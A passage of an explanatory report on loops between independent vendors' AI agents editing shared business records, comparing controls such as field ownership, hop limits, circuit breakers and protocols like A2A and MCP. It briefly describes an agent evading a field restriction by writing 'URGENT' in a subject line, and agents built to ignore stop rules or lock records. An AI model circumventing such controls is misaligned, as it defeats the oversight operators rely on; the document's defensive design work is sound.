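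Separate identities fail when agents use a person's login, as they do in some products. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* explains that an agent connecting through the company's own Model Context Protocol servers acts with the permissions of the user who authorized it, and the audit trail names that user. Salesforce presents this as a way to keep a person accountable. But if Ana authorizes both the sales agent and the data-cleaning agent, the audit trail attributes both agents' changes to her. The logs mark which requests came through these servers, so the wholesaler could separate the agents' changes from the ones Ana made herself, but it couldn't use that mark to tell the two agents apart.

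### Field ownership

Field ownership lets only one named writer change a given field. The best-documented example is in Kubernetes, where at least one project, Strimzi, adopted it because of update loops. Strimzi runs the messaging system Apache Kafka on Kubernetes. When another program modifies the objects Strimzi manages, Strimzi overwrites the change, and the two can end up in a loop (Strimzi, 2026). This is direct evidence of loops between independently built programs, though these programs follow fixed rules and manage software, not business records.

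The owner can prevent loops by recording which program manages each field and refusing conflicting changes. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes such a system. A program sends its name and only the fields it needs to set, and Kubernetes records that program as the manager of those fields. If a second program tries to apply a different value to one of them, Kubernetes refuses and reports a conflict. The second program can then leave the field out of its request, accept the current value and become a joint manager, or force its own value through and take over the field.

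On a business platform, an administrator can often get a similar result with permissions. Salesforce, for example, enforces restrictions on individual fields for agents that connect through its servers. If the wholesaler lets only the routing agent change priorities, the platform rejects the support agent's first attempt to save High, so Northgate's ticket never changes. If only the support agent could change priorities, the ticket would change once, to High.

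Either way, someone at the wholesaler has to decide whether a contract customer's invoice request deserves High priority. Having to make that decision is the main drawback of field ownership, but it is also why field ownership works. If both agents' settings are justified, the company can split the field in two. The support agent could record the customer's contract level while the routing agent records urgency, and only urgency would trigger a text message to the duty manager.

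Ownership that programs can override offers much less protection. In Kubernetes, an ordinary update never fails because of an ownership conflict, and the field passes to whichever program made the change. The Kubernetes documentation also strongly recommends that controllers always force their values on objects they own and manage, since they may be unable to resolve a conflict. If the developers of two controllers both regard an object as theirs and follow this advice, any field the controllers disagree on changes owner with every write, and the loop continues.

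Transferring control of a field also requires care. In one of Kubernetes' examples, a user asked for three copies of a program and now wants an autoscaler to manage the number. If the user gives up the field before the autoscaler writes to it, the number falls to the default of one, so the user should keep the field until the autoscaler has taken it over. The wholesaler would face the same problem if it switched off one agent's access to delivery dates before the new owner had filled any in.

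Field ownership also doesn't prevent loops that run through different fields. In the wholesaler's stock list, for example, the purchasing agent owns the reorder quantity and the web-shop agent owns the demand forecast. Each agent writes only to its own field, so the platform allows every write. But the web-shop agent still bases its forecast on the latest order, so orders keep growing by 10% each round.

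To break this loop, the wholesaler could block the web-shop agent from reading purchase orders, so that it has to base its forecast on something else, preferably sales. This might not work if the vendor's product needs that field. An agent that uses a language model can also get around a restriction. If the support agent can't set a ticket to High, it might write "URGENT" in the subject line, and the routing agent might react to that.

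### Precedence between writers

A precedence rule lets several agents write to a field but ranks them. This suits fields for which one agent has the best data but doesn't always supply a value.

ServiceNow uses such rules for its configuration database, a list of a company's computers and software that several scanning tools keep up to date. ServiceNow's *Create a CI reconciliation rule* (2024) warns that without these rules, the tools can overwrite each other's values. The rules let an administrator rank the tools for each field. After one tool has updated a field, the platform accepts later changes only from that tool or a higher-ranked one. ServiceNow's *Create a reconciliation rule for a non-CMDB table* extends the method to records outside the configuration database.

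The rules have an exception for old values. If the tool that last updated a field has not updated it again within a set time, a lower-ranked tool may change it. ServiceNow's *Create a data refresh rule*, updated in June 2026, still includes this exception. It is useful when the higher-ranked tool has stopped working, but it can turn a fast loop into a slow one. Suppose the routing agent outranks the support agent on priorities, and a value expires after 24 hours. The support agent saves High, the routing agent changes it to Normal, and the platform rejects High for a day. Then the support agent can set High again, and the routing agent reverses it 30 seconds later. The ticket changes about twice a day instead of 2,880 times, so a check for rapid changes would probably never detect the loop.

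ServiceNow can also store the value every tool reported and pick one by a general rule, such as taking the value most tools reported or the largest value. Keeping all the reports makes disagreements visible. But taking the largest value would be a poor rule for the wholesaler's order quantities, because in a loop that keeps raising them, the newest figure would always be chosen.

Sync tools between two vendors' systems offer simpler choices. In July 2026, HubSpot, which sells its own CRM, listed four settings for each field that its product shares with Salesforce. Salesforce's value can replace HubSpot's always, or only when Salesforce's isn't blank. The field can also stay separate in each system, or sync both ways, with the most recent value replacing the older one. Two-way sync doesn't prevent loops, because each agent's change is the most recent one when it arrives. It is also the only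 setting HubSpot allows for the field that shows which employee owns a record. If an agent in each system assigns salespeople by different rules, the company can't use this tool to give one system priority and stop the agents from reassigning a customer back and forth.

### Origin tags and hop limits

Besides revealing a loop, an origin tag can let a program ignore a change. For example, Moore recommends labeling automatic email replies with a header field called Auto-Submitted. Its value is "auto-replied" for automatic answers and "auto-generated" for messages such as scheduled reports. An automatic responder should not answer a message with either value. If the wholesaler's support agent labels its replies and a supplier's responder follows the standard, the exchange ends after one reply. The wholesaler can label its own messages and respect other companies' labels, but it can't make a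 supplier do the same.

A platform can avoid this weakness by applying the rule itself. GitHub lets developers define workflows, automated jobs that start when something happens in a code repository, and it issues each workflow a temporary credential. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most changes made with that credential don't start another workflow. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, new workflows can start only after a person with write access approves them. The rule doesn't apply to changes made with other credentials, such as a personal access token, and GitHub suggests using those when a developer wants one workflow to start another. The rule therefore wouldn't normally apply to an outside vendor's agent that has its own credential.

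The wholesaler's ticketing platform could treat all agents' logins this way and not notify any agent of another agent's changes. If the support agent set Northgate's ticket to High, the routing agent would not be notified. But an agent that checks tickets on a timer would still find the change. The rule would also break useful sequences of agent actions, such as when the routing agent needs to assign a ticket that the support agent has just classified.

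A hop limit is less strict, because it allows a chain of reactions up to a set length. AWS Lambda, for example, stops a chain after about 16 runs, and AWS (2026) announced in August that this protection now covers all its commercial regions. When Lambda stops a chain, it leaves the program's other triggers running, so unrelated work continues. AWS says that its warning email may take up to three and a half hours to arrive and that it sends at most one a day for each program. A usage counter updates immediately, so a company that wants to know sooner can set an alarm on the counter.

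Agents from different vendors rarely pass tags to each other, but the platform could count hops without them. It could treat a change as the next hop if it closely follows another agent's change to the same field. With a limit of ten, Northgate's ticket would stop changing at 10:04:30, and the wholesaler would avoid 2,870 changes on the first day. The ticket would stay at Normal only because the limit is even, and an odd limit such as nine would leave it at High.

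Hop limits work worst when each step causes several more. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, calls counting hops "a weapon of last resort" and gives an extreme example in which a user forwards each of three email accounts to the other two, so the number of messages doubles at every hop. With a limit of 50 hops, one message produces 2^50 error messages, more than a quadrillion. The wholesaler's growing ticket loop multiplies by only 1.1 each round. A limit of ten rounds would hold it to an average of about 19 tickets per original ticket, compared with 1,281 after fifty rounds.

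Bernstein's solution was to record the path as well as its length. Each address adds itself to a list in the message and rejects any message that already lists it. If at least two of the three accounts do this, the message bounces only a few times. A platform could prevent an agent from changing a field twice in the same chain, which would stop the loop on Northgate's ticket after two changes. This rule would also block an agent with a good reason to change the field again.

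Both methods work only if every system in the chain preserves the tags. Cisco's email security product stops a message after 100 relays, and Cisco lists removal of the header that records each relay as a common cause of runaway loops. Bernstein warned that other systems can defeat any protection against mail loops, and another vendor's agent can likewise defeat a tag by removing it.

### Tolerance bands and waiting periods

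A tolerance band is a range of values close enough to the target that the platform refuses further corrections. Suppose the wholesaler wants 100 ovens in stock and accepts anything from 90 to 110. Two purchasing agents, each correcting 80% of any difference from the target, take the stock from 60 to 124, then 86, then 109. The platform then refuses further orders and returns because 109 is within the band. Without the band, the agents would keep making smaller and smaller corrections.

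The band doesn't help if the swings never shrink, for example when the stock alternates between 60 and 140. A band wide enough to include both values would stop the loop, but it would also prevent anyone from ordering ovens when only 60 were left.

A band can stop a growing loop at its first step if the band is wider than the loop's growth per round. Suppose the platform uses a 15% band, rejecting any new forecast that differs from the current one by less than 15%. If the purchasing agent orders 110 units against a forecast of 100, the platform rejects a new forecast of 110, and orders stay at 110. With a 5% band, the platform would accept the new forecast and the loop would continue. However, the 15% band also keeps the forecast from reflecting a real 10% rise in demand.

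The platform can impose a waiting period, which lets an agent change a value but makes every agent wait before changing it back. If the wait is four hours and both agents try again as soon as it ends, Northgate's ticket changes six times a day, and the duty manager gets three text messages instead of 1,440. Moore recommends the same kind of wait for out-of-office replies, with a default of seven days. Two responders that used this wait but ignored each other's labels would exchange about two messages a week.

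Waiting periods are especially useful when an agent relies on old readings. For example, the purchasing agent kept ordering 40 more ovens while its first delivery was on the way. If the platform allowed only one order for ovens every three days, the first 40 would arrive before the agent could order more, and the stock would reach 100 instead of 180. The same rule would stop two agents from each ordering 40 ovens at the same moment. The rule has to apply to the product rather than to individual purchase orders, because each order is a separate record.

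The wait needs to be at least as long as the delay it is meant to cover, but it delays sensible changes just as much. If a hotel buys 30 ovens on Tuesday, the purchasing agent can't restock until Thursday. If an agent wrongly marks an outage as Normal, another agent can't correct it for four hours. The wholesaler could exempt its employees from the wait, but an agent using Ana's login would then be exempt too.

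### A write budget for each record

A write budget limits how many changes agents can make to one record in a given time. Zendesk, for example, lets one user update the same ticket up to 30 times in ten minutes (Zendesk, *Rate limits*). It extended its limits on ticket updates to accounts created before July 2019, starting on 30 July (Zendesk, 2026).

The loop on Northgate's ticket would stay well within this limit. The support and routing agents each make ten changes in ten minutes, so even if they shared a login, they would make only 20. Two agents with separate logins could change one ticket 8,640 times a day without exceeding the limit. A program that exceeds it receives an error message with the number of seconds to wait, and can continue after that if it follows the instructions.

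The wholesaler could set a much stricter budget, such as 12 agent changes per ticket per day. Northgate's ticket would use up this budget by 10:05:30, and the wholesaler would avoid the other 2,868 changes. But the next day the support agent would go back to setting the priority to High and the routing agent to Normal, and after 30 days the ticket would have changed 360 times. Each day, once the priority changes had used up the ticket's budget, the support agent couldn't even record that it had sent the invoice. A separate budget for each field would avoid that problem.

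A budget that counts changes can also fail to catch a harmful loop that makes few of them. The growing loop between the purchasing and web-shop agents may produce only one order a day. After 12 rounds, the purchasing agent has made only 12 changes, but the order is more than three times its original size. Here the wholesaler should limit the units ordered per week. A budget per record also doesn't stop a loop that keeps opening new tickets, because each ticket starts with a full budget.

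### A circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops automated activity that crosses a limit and keeps it stopped until a timer runs out or a person restarts it. On Northgate's ticket, the limit could be the third answered reversal, one of the detection signals described earlier. The ticket would reach that limit with its fifth change, at 10:02. The platform would then block all agents from changing the priority and send an employee the two agents' names, the values they set and the time of each change.

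Freezing only the disputed field is usually better than freezing the whole ticket, because other work can continue. The company also has to choose which value to keep. For a "do not contact" mark, the cautious choice is to leave the mark on. For a priority, the value before the loop began may be best, since the latest one depends only on which agent acted last. Blocking just one of the two agents would be risky because the other would keep acting, as happened when trading firms paused separately in the flash crash.

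It is better for a person to reset the breaker than a timer. If the breaker reset itself every hour, the agents would make about five more changes each time, or 120 a day. An employee can end the conflict, but only by changing a rule or assigning the field to one agent. If the wholesaler receives 500 tickets a day and one in 50 causes this conflict, an employee who takes five minutes to settle each one separately would spend 50 minutes a day on them. Correcting the rule once would eliminate that daily work.

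For the growing stock orders, the breaker has to compare each order with a number that the agents can't influence, such as actual sales. It might freeze ordering when an order exceeds sales by more than 50%. If the wholesaler sells 100 units a round, the breaker lets through orders of 110, 121, 133 and 146, then stops the order for 161. By then the company has bought about 110 units too many, so the breaker limits the loss but doesn't prevent it.

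The table compares the measures on Northgate's ticket.

| Measure | Changes in the first 24 hours | Changes avoided | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or Zendesk's published limit | 2,880 | 0 | The loop continues |
| Field ownership | 0 or 1 | At least 2,879 | The priority stays as its owner set it |
| Precedence that expires after 24 hours | 2 | 2,878 | About two changes a day |
| Four-hour waiting period | 6 | 2,874 | Six changes a day |
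| Hop limit of ten | 10 | 2,870 | A later change can start a new chain |
| Budget of 12 changes a day | 12 | 2,868 | Twelve changes a day |
| Circuit breaker | 5 | 2,875 | The priority stays frozen until a person decides |

All the measures except Zendesk's limit prevent more than 99% of the changes. More importantly, only field ownership and the circuit breaker make somebody settle the disagreement, as the last column shows.

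### Limits designed for heavy traffic

Many of the limits on business platforms exist to protect the platform from overload, so a loop that makes two changes a minute can pass unnoticed even if it leaves a ticket with the wrong priority. Zendesk says it extended its ticket limits to keep its data centers stable and performance consistent between accounts. Salesforce also describes the consumption limits in its terms for agents as protection against system instability.

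Other limits apply only to automation inside the platform. The current cloud version of Jira limits chains of automation rules to ten runs. Jira can also disable a rule that queues too many tasks, which is a kind of circuit breaker, but the record stays open to further changes. Microsoft's Dataverse stops a chain of plug-ins (custom code that runs inside the platform) when it becomes too deep, and customers can't raise the limit. An outside agent's changes may not count towards either chain limit.

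Built-in protection can also have gaps. Atlassian's bug report *Assets Automation* describes a rule that writes a fixed value to an item whenever somebody updates it. If an administrator allows other rules to trigger this one, it can run in a loop. The person who reported the bug expected Jira to detect the loop and stop it after one or two runs.

The vendors' own descriptions of these controls don't show how well they work between agents from different companies. None of the controls described here for Salesforce, Dataverse, ServiceNow, HubSpot, Zendesk or Jira checks for two outside agents that keep reversing each other's changes. A company that wants such a check will probably have to build it from the platform's change history and permission settings.

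### Testing a new agent before launch

The wholesaler can catch some loops before customers notice them. If it wants to add the routing agent to a ticket queue where the support agent already works, it can start by replaying last month's tickets to the routing agent in a copy of the system and recording the changes the agent tries to make. If the routing agent tries to lower a priority that the support agent had raised, the two may conflict.

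Replay can't show a complete loop, because the recorded actions don't change in response to the agent being tested. When the routing agent changes High to Normal, the recorded support agent still does what it did last month. So the wholesaler also has to run both agents live in the copy. This requires test access to every product, which vendors may charge for. The copy must not send real emails or orders.

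Microsoft advises companies to test its agent identities on one limited task outside their live system first. Its checklist covers permitted and forbidden actions and whether the agent's changes appear in the audit trail. An agent could pass all these checks and still form a loop with another vendor's agent, as the two purchasing agents did.

A joint test should deliberately include cases likely to cause conflicts. If one ticket in 50 causes a conflict, the wholesaler would need 149 random tickets for a 95% chance of including at least one, and if one in 1,000 does, it would need about 3,000. It is much quicker to write a ticket for every combination of contract and outage and check whether its priority stops changing. For agents that run infrequently, testers can shorten the timers so that a monthly clean-up runs every few minutes.

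Even a good joint test covers only the agents, settings and versions it included. The seven agents can form 120 different groups of two or more, and a group that works well may start to loop when one agent is switched off for maintenance. An agent that uses a language model may also behave differently on the next run. Vendors update their products, sometimes without the customer doing anything, so the wholesaler would have to repeat the test regularly. The test would still miss loops that pass through a supplier's agent, which the wholesaler can't copy.

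### Whether strict limits defeat the purpose

Companies buy agents to act quickly and without supervision, so every refused change makes the agents less useful, and some limits would make them much less useful. If an employee needed 30 seconds to approve each of the sales agent's 500 saves a day, the approvals would take more than four hours. A busy customer's record that changes six times an hour would use up a budget of 12 changes in two hours, even without a loop.

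Atlassian's *Rovo Agents*, an unresolved customer suggestion, describes the trouble a fixed limit can cause. To keep the system stable, Jira's automation can call Atlassian's own AI agents only up to a set rate for each customer. When many rules run at once, some of those calls fail, and staff have little to explain why because the log doesn't mention the limit. Jira doesn't queue or retry the failed calls, so later steps that depend on them also fail, which can leave work half done.

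This objection is strong against low limits on all activity but weak against field ownership, which lets agents work as fast as they like on their own fields. A circuit breaker that counts answered reversals also does not interrupt most work, since ordinary corrections seldom go back and forth several times. Bernstein made a similar choice with hop limits. Some legitimate messages took as many as 20 hops, so one of the programs allowed 100 and relied on more precise checks to stop most loops earlier.

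The wholesaler could do the same by assigning an owner to each disputed field, putting circuit breakers on fields where a wrong value would be expensive, and setting a generous budget of changes for everything else. Payments and large purchase orders deserve stricter treatment because they are hard to undo, and a delay of a few hours may cost less than one unnecessary round of a loop. An error in the short form of Northgate's name would do less harm, so the wholesaler could reasonably let the agents make a few extra changes to it before anyone steps in.

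## What would vendors have to agree on?

The wholesaler can limit what agents do to its own tickets, but it has no control over an agent that works for one of its customers. Suppose Northgate's buying agent opens a ticket with the wholesaler because an invoice lists ten ovens and only nine arrived. The wholesaler's support agent will credit the missing oven once it receives the signed delivery note, but the buying agent has instructions to release delivery notes only after a supplier accepts the claim. Each agent keeps rewording its request while it waits for the other.

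tianpan.co's *When Both Sides of the Ticket Are Bots* describes a similar exchange, in which two companies' agents go back and forth eleven times about an invoice before the conversation dies. Nobody notices until the customer's finance chief asks about the missing credit. This is an illustration, not a documented case, but the explanation of why nobody notices is plausible. Companies usually bring in an employee when the software loses confidence, or when a customer sounds angry or repeats a question. Two language models write fluent, polite messages and rephrase their requests, so none of these alarms goes off.

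The wholesaler could limit its own agent to ten messages per ticket. That would end the exchange without settling the claim, and the buying agent might open another ticket. Bringing in an employee helps less if Northgate doesn't do the same, because the employee then has to argue with a program that can't make an exception. If each agent independently called a person in half of all stuck exchanges, both companies would have a person involved in only a quarter of them, and in half, one company's employee would face the other company's agent.

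tianpan.co suggests checking whether the list of proposed solutions is getting shorter. If the agents have discussed a credit, a replacement and a discount, and all three are still open after ten messages, they are probably stuck. The alarm should then call a person at both companies, through a status that both agents share. The wholesaler can build the check alone, but the shared status requires an agreement.

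### What a standard would carry

A standard for preventing or ending such loops would need to carry four things:

- who the agent is and whom it acts for
- what it is trying to keep true of a record
- what caused each change
- a signal that the agents are stuck and need a person

Vendors would have to agree on how agents identify themselves. If the buying agent logs in with Northgate's ordinary key, the wholesaler can't distinguish it from Northgate's staff or block it without blocking Northgate. tianpan.co recommends a login token that names the customer, the agent and the authority the customer has given it.

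Declared goals would let a platform find some conflicts before they start, such as the one over Northgate's priority, where no value suits both agents. But this wouldn't catch every loop, since the two purchasing agents had the same target and still kept overshooting it. An agent that uses a language model may also act differently from its declared goals.

To show what caused a change, vendors would have to pass along something like the origin tags a company can use internally. A stop signal would have to halt writes by both agents, specify which value stays in the meantime, and include a contact at each company.

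### What the current protocols cover

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 and that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. By design, other agents learn nothing about its tools, memory or plans.

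Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists what an agent's card can contain, including the organization that provides the agent and a digital signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the signer approved it. As Ghumare points out, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The card has no field for the customer the agent acts for or the condition the agent is trying to maintain.

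An A2A task can pause because the agent needs more input or because it needs authorization, but neither state means that the exchange is stuck. In the oven dispute, the support agent could truthfully report that it needs input because it is waiting for the delivery note, and the buying agent would ask for the credit again. The authorization state is closer, because it can mean that a person has to approve something, and an agent can pass the request to the agent that gave it the work. But it doesn't call in a person at both companies. Vendors could add a signal that reports a stuck exchange and calls in both people as an extension, and the protocol lets an agent require anyone who works with it to support that extension.

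A2A also covers only agents that contact each other, and the wholesaler's support and routing agents never do. Cockroach Labs' *A2A Is Now an Open Standard. The Data Layer Underneath It Isn't* (2026) argues that the protocol doesn't specify what happens when two agents change the same data. Cockroach Labs, which sells a database, recommends serializability as the remedy. Serializability would stop two agents from both claiming a task, but it wouldn't stop the loop over Northgate's priority, because the agents' updates were already serializable.

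The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is more relevant to the problem because a platform that supports it receives agents' changes directly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the latest version in July. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends but does not require that an agent's software send its name and version with each request, and the protocol doesn't verify them. The *Overview* also says platforms should not use the name to make security decisions or treat agents differently. To enforce field ownership, a platform therefore has to rely on logins, which agents may share.

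MCP also reserves a place in each message for a trace identifier, which engineers use to follow one request through several systems. If the sales agent sends one when it shortens Northgate's name, the platform can log it. But the data-cleaning agent reads about the change later, in the record or a change notice, so the trace continues only if the platform stores the identifier with the record and passes it on, and that agent then copies it.

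A platform can also respond to an MCP request by asking for more information. It could use this to request a person's decision after the third answered reversal, but each platform would have to design that rule itself, and an agent running overnight may have nobody to ask.

Government work has concentrated on identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). That month, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project on identifying agents, linking them to the people they act for and logging their actions (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The project would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it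 may not help with an agent like Northgate's.

The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still described the project as planned. The US government also lacks a unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, an intelligence official, Doug Cossa, said in August (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

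| What a standard would carry | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 | NIST proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the agent is | Card, with optional signature | Unverified name, plus the login | Main subject |
| Whom it acts for | No field on the card | Only through the login | Included |
| What it is trying to keep true | No | No | Asks how to convey intent |
| What caused a change | Links messages and tasks, not changes to records | Optional trace identifier | Logging and tracking of data |
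| Stuck, needs a person | Can pause a task for input or approval | Can pause a request for input | Asks how to tie approvals to people |

Identity is the best covered of these, and neither protocol has a standard way to declare a goal.

### Three kinds of conflict in mobile networks

Mobile networks offer the most developed precedent, though only by analogy. Open radio access networks (O-RAN) let an operator combine equipment and software from different vendors. A controller runs programs called xApps, which adjust the radio network every 10 milliseconds to one second. One xApp may adjust it to improve coverage while another adjusts it to save energy. According to *QACM* (2024), xApps from different vendors typically don't share information with each other.

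The O-RAN Alliance, the consortium that writes the specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two programs control the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they control different settings, but one program's setting has a known effect on something the other is responsible for. In an implicit conflict, they also control different settings, but nobody knows about the effect beforehand. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) complain in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* that the Alliance's definitions lack good examples and that the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts is hard to understand. The radio examples below come from their work.

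| Kind | Mobile network | Wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One program raises a transmitter's power for coverage, and another lowers it to save energy | The support agent sets a ticket to High, and the routing agent sets it to Normal |
| Indirect | One program tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which another program is supposed to prevent | The purchasing agent raises an order, and the web-shop agent's forecast rises because it uses past orders |
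| Implicit | One program moves users to a neighboring cell, while another lowers that cell's power | The routing agent gives Ben more tickets because he answers quickly, while the scheduling agent fills his free mornings with meetings |

An administrator can find possible direct conflicts in a list of which agents may write to which fields, and can remove them by assigning ownership of each field. To find indirect conflicts, the administrator also needs to know which fields affect which results. A list of write permissions would not reveal the conflict over Ben's mornings, because neither agent uses the other's records. The wholesaler would notice only that customers were waiting longer.

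Wadud and colleagues describe a system that starts from this kind of symptom by monitoring measures such as the share of dropped calls. When a measure misses its target, the system looks up which setting changed most recently, which programs use that setting and which program is responsible for the measure. If its tables contain no link between the setting and the measure, it classifies the conflict as implicit. The wholesaler could do the same with waiting times by checking recent changes to Ben's tickets and calendar.

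An operator can also test programs before installing them. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) runs each program in a test network, records its effects and estimates how badly it would clash with others. This partly solves the problem of hidden goals, since the operator can learn what a program does without the vendor explaining why. In one test, a program that maximized data speed and one that saved energy kept reversing each other's allocation of radio capacity. Data speed fell to about half of what the first program achieved alone, yet the network used more capacity than the second program used alone. Programs with similar goals could also reduce users' speed by 16%.

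Such tests have limits. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that methods used before installation depend on the quality of their profiles and estimates. Brach del Prever and colleagues found that a conflict's severity depends on operating conditions. The speed and energy programs may behave alike when few people are using the network, so a test run then could miss their conflict.

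### A test on one radio setting

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) tested a way to handle a direct conflict while the network is running, using a simulation of 13 base stations and 117 devices. Every half second, one program could ask for more transmitting power to improve coverage, and another could ask for less to save energy. The study compared three policies across 20 runs with matching random conditions.

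The researchers' own method predicts how strong the weakest signal will be if both requests go through. It allows for an error of 3.36 decibels, which they had measured in ten separate runs. If the prediction exceeds the minimum by at least that margin, the controller accepts both requests. If it falls short by more than that margin, the controller reduces or blocks the power cut. Otherwise, the controller delays the cut for up to two rounds and waits for new readings.

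| Policy | Data speed (megabits per second) | Energy used (joules) | Signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both requests | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Always favor coverage | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| New method | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The new method did best on every measure, but the signal was still too weak more than half the time. In one run with 400 conflicts, the policy that always favored coverage intervened every time, while the new method intervened 280 times. The researchers describe this as 30% fewer interventions, but acknowledge that the reduction is less than 5% if they also count another 101 cases in which the new method held back the power cut. They tested only one pair of programs, and their simple way of predicting the signal may work less well in a dense city.

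The method depends on a controller that receives every request, knows which program sent it and has a number to protect, such as signal strength. Business records often lack such a number. A "do not contact" mark, for example, has none. But business records may be easier to manage in another respect, because supply chains and information systems change more slowly and predictably than radio conditions, as Brach del Prever and colleagues point out. The wholesaler could take an hour to compare two requests about stock, while the radio controller has half a second.

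O-RAN has an agreed vocabulary for conflicts and a shared place to deal with them, but Wadud and colleagues write that the Alliance's specification covers how to resolve conflicts only briefly. Much of the research uses simulations, because operators are reluctant to experiment on live networks and most xApps are not open source.

### Why a vendor might not cooperate

A vendor may look bad to its customer if its agent yields to another vendor's. If the routing agent leaves Northgate's ticket at High, its dashboard shows a ticket that breaks the routing rule. If it keeps changing the ticket to Normal, the dashboard shows completed corrections. Persisting looks better whatever the support agent does, but the wholesaler suffers the consequences.

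The wholesaler could change this by paying only for changes still in place a day later. In the loop over Northgate's name, no change lasts longer than 15 minutes, so neither vendor would earn anything from it. The rule might also tempt a vendor to build an agent that locks records so others can't change them.

Declaring a goal can cost money too. In the earlier price war, shop A would not go below $70. If shop B had known this, it could have charged $69.30 immediately, without a price war. A buying agent that declares the highest price it will accept will probably pay that price. Inside one company, each vendor could share the values its agent accepts with only the platform, which could report only whether they overlap. That would reveal little about ticket priorities. But if a vendor's main selling point is its method for choosing order quantities, a platform that repeatedly received these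 values could learn a good deal about that method.

### Fault when both agents worked as specified

Suppose each text message about Northgate's invoice request costs five cents, so that the 1,440 messages on the first day cost $72. The vendors of the support agent and the routing agent can each show that there would have been no loop without the other's agent. Both can add that the wholesaler chose the settings, so asking whose absence would have prevented the loss doesn't settle who should pay.

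A standard could make this easier by giving each vendor a specific duty. If it had required both agents to stop after the third answered reversal, the duty manager would have received three messages, at a cost of 15 cents. The loop could have continued only if both agents broke the rule, so their vendors could reasonably share the cost of the other 1,437 messages.

The rule would also give vendors an incentive to break it. If only the support agent ignores it, the loop ends and the ticket stays at High, the value that agent set. To prevent this, the platform has to freeze the field instead of relying on the agents to stop.

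### Standards, platform control or negotiation

With a common standard, each vendor would do the work once instead of making a separate agreement with every other vendor, including those that supply the wholesaler's customers. Competing companies can adopt a protocol quickly. A2A reached version 1.0 eleven months after its release, and Anthropic reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

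However, vendors have an obvious reason to adopt those protocols, which let agents do more. The reason to adopt a stop signal is less obvious, because it makes agents do less and works best when both agents support it. If five of the wholesaler's seven vendors adopted the standard, both agents would support it in only 10 of the 21 possible pairs. tianpan.co also notes that "a schema for messages is not an agreement about behavior," so a standard message format would not by itself settle how agents respond to a stop signal.

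The company that runs the main record platform could act without waiting for every vendor to agree. It receives every change to its records, and it can require separate logins, store the cause of each change and freeze a disputed field. This arrangement is the closest to O-RAN's controller, and it works even if an agent ignores a stop signal.

However, the platform's owner may also be a competitor. Salesforce, for example, sells its own agents, which work on the same records as other vendors' agents. It could give its own agents precedence, or use other agents' declared goals to improve its products. A company that relies on one platform for these protections would also find that platform harder to leave. And no platform has authority over both the wholesaler's tickets and Northgate's purchasing system.

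More capable agents might resolve conflicts by themselves, including implicit ones that aren't listed in any standard. In Anthropic's backend experiment, the newest model's agents nearly always reached a truce without any special protocol. Negotiation could also be quick for small claims. In an example from tianpan.co, two agents settle a $40 shipping refund in 90 seconds instead of nine days.

Agents that follow fixed rules can't negotiate, and agents that can negotiate may settle on something neither company wants. An article on tianpan.co cites research in which deadlock was one of the most persistent failures between negotiating agents, and was worst when both were told to be assertive. It also reports that a more capable model tends to get the better deal, so a company with a cheaper model could lose money in every settlement. The article recommends letting agents settle only small,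 reversible claims by themselves, requiring a person's approval for larger ones, and keeping agents out of matters such as security incidents and deleting data.

For records inside one company, control by the platform looks like the most practical of these options, provided the company, not the platform's owner, sets the order of precedence. Between companies, a standard stop signal seems the best place to start, because an agent can use it to report that it is stuck without revealing its goal.

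Until such a signal exists, companies can write one into their contracts. tianpan.co recommends clauses that require agents to identify themselves, define what each may settle, and set a point at which both companies bring in a person. For Northgate and the wholesaler, that point could be ten messages or one working day. Each company would name an employee with authority to settle the claim, and either employee could end the dispute over the missing oven by sending the delivery note or accepting the claim first. The wholesaler could add the clause to its standard terms, but the clause would work only if each customer also set up its agent to follow it.
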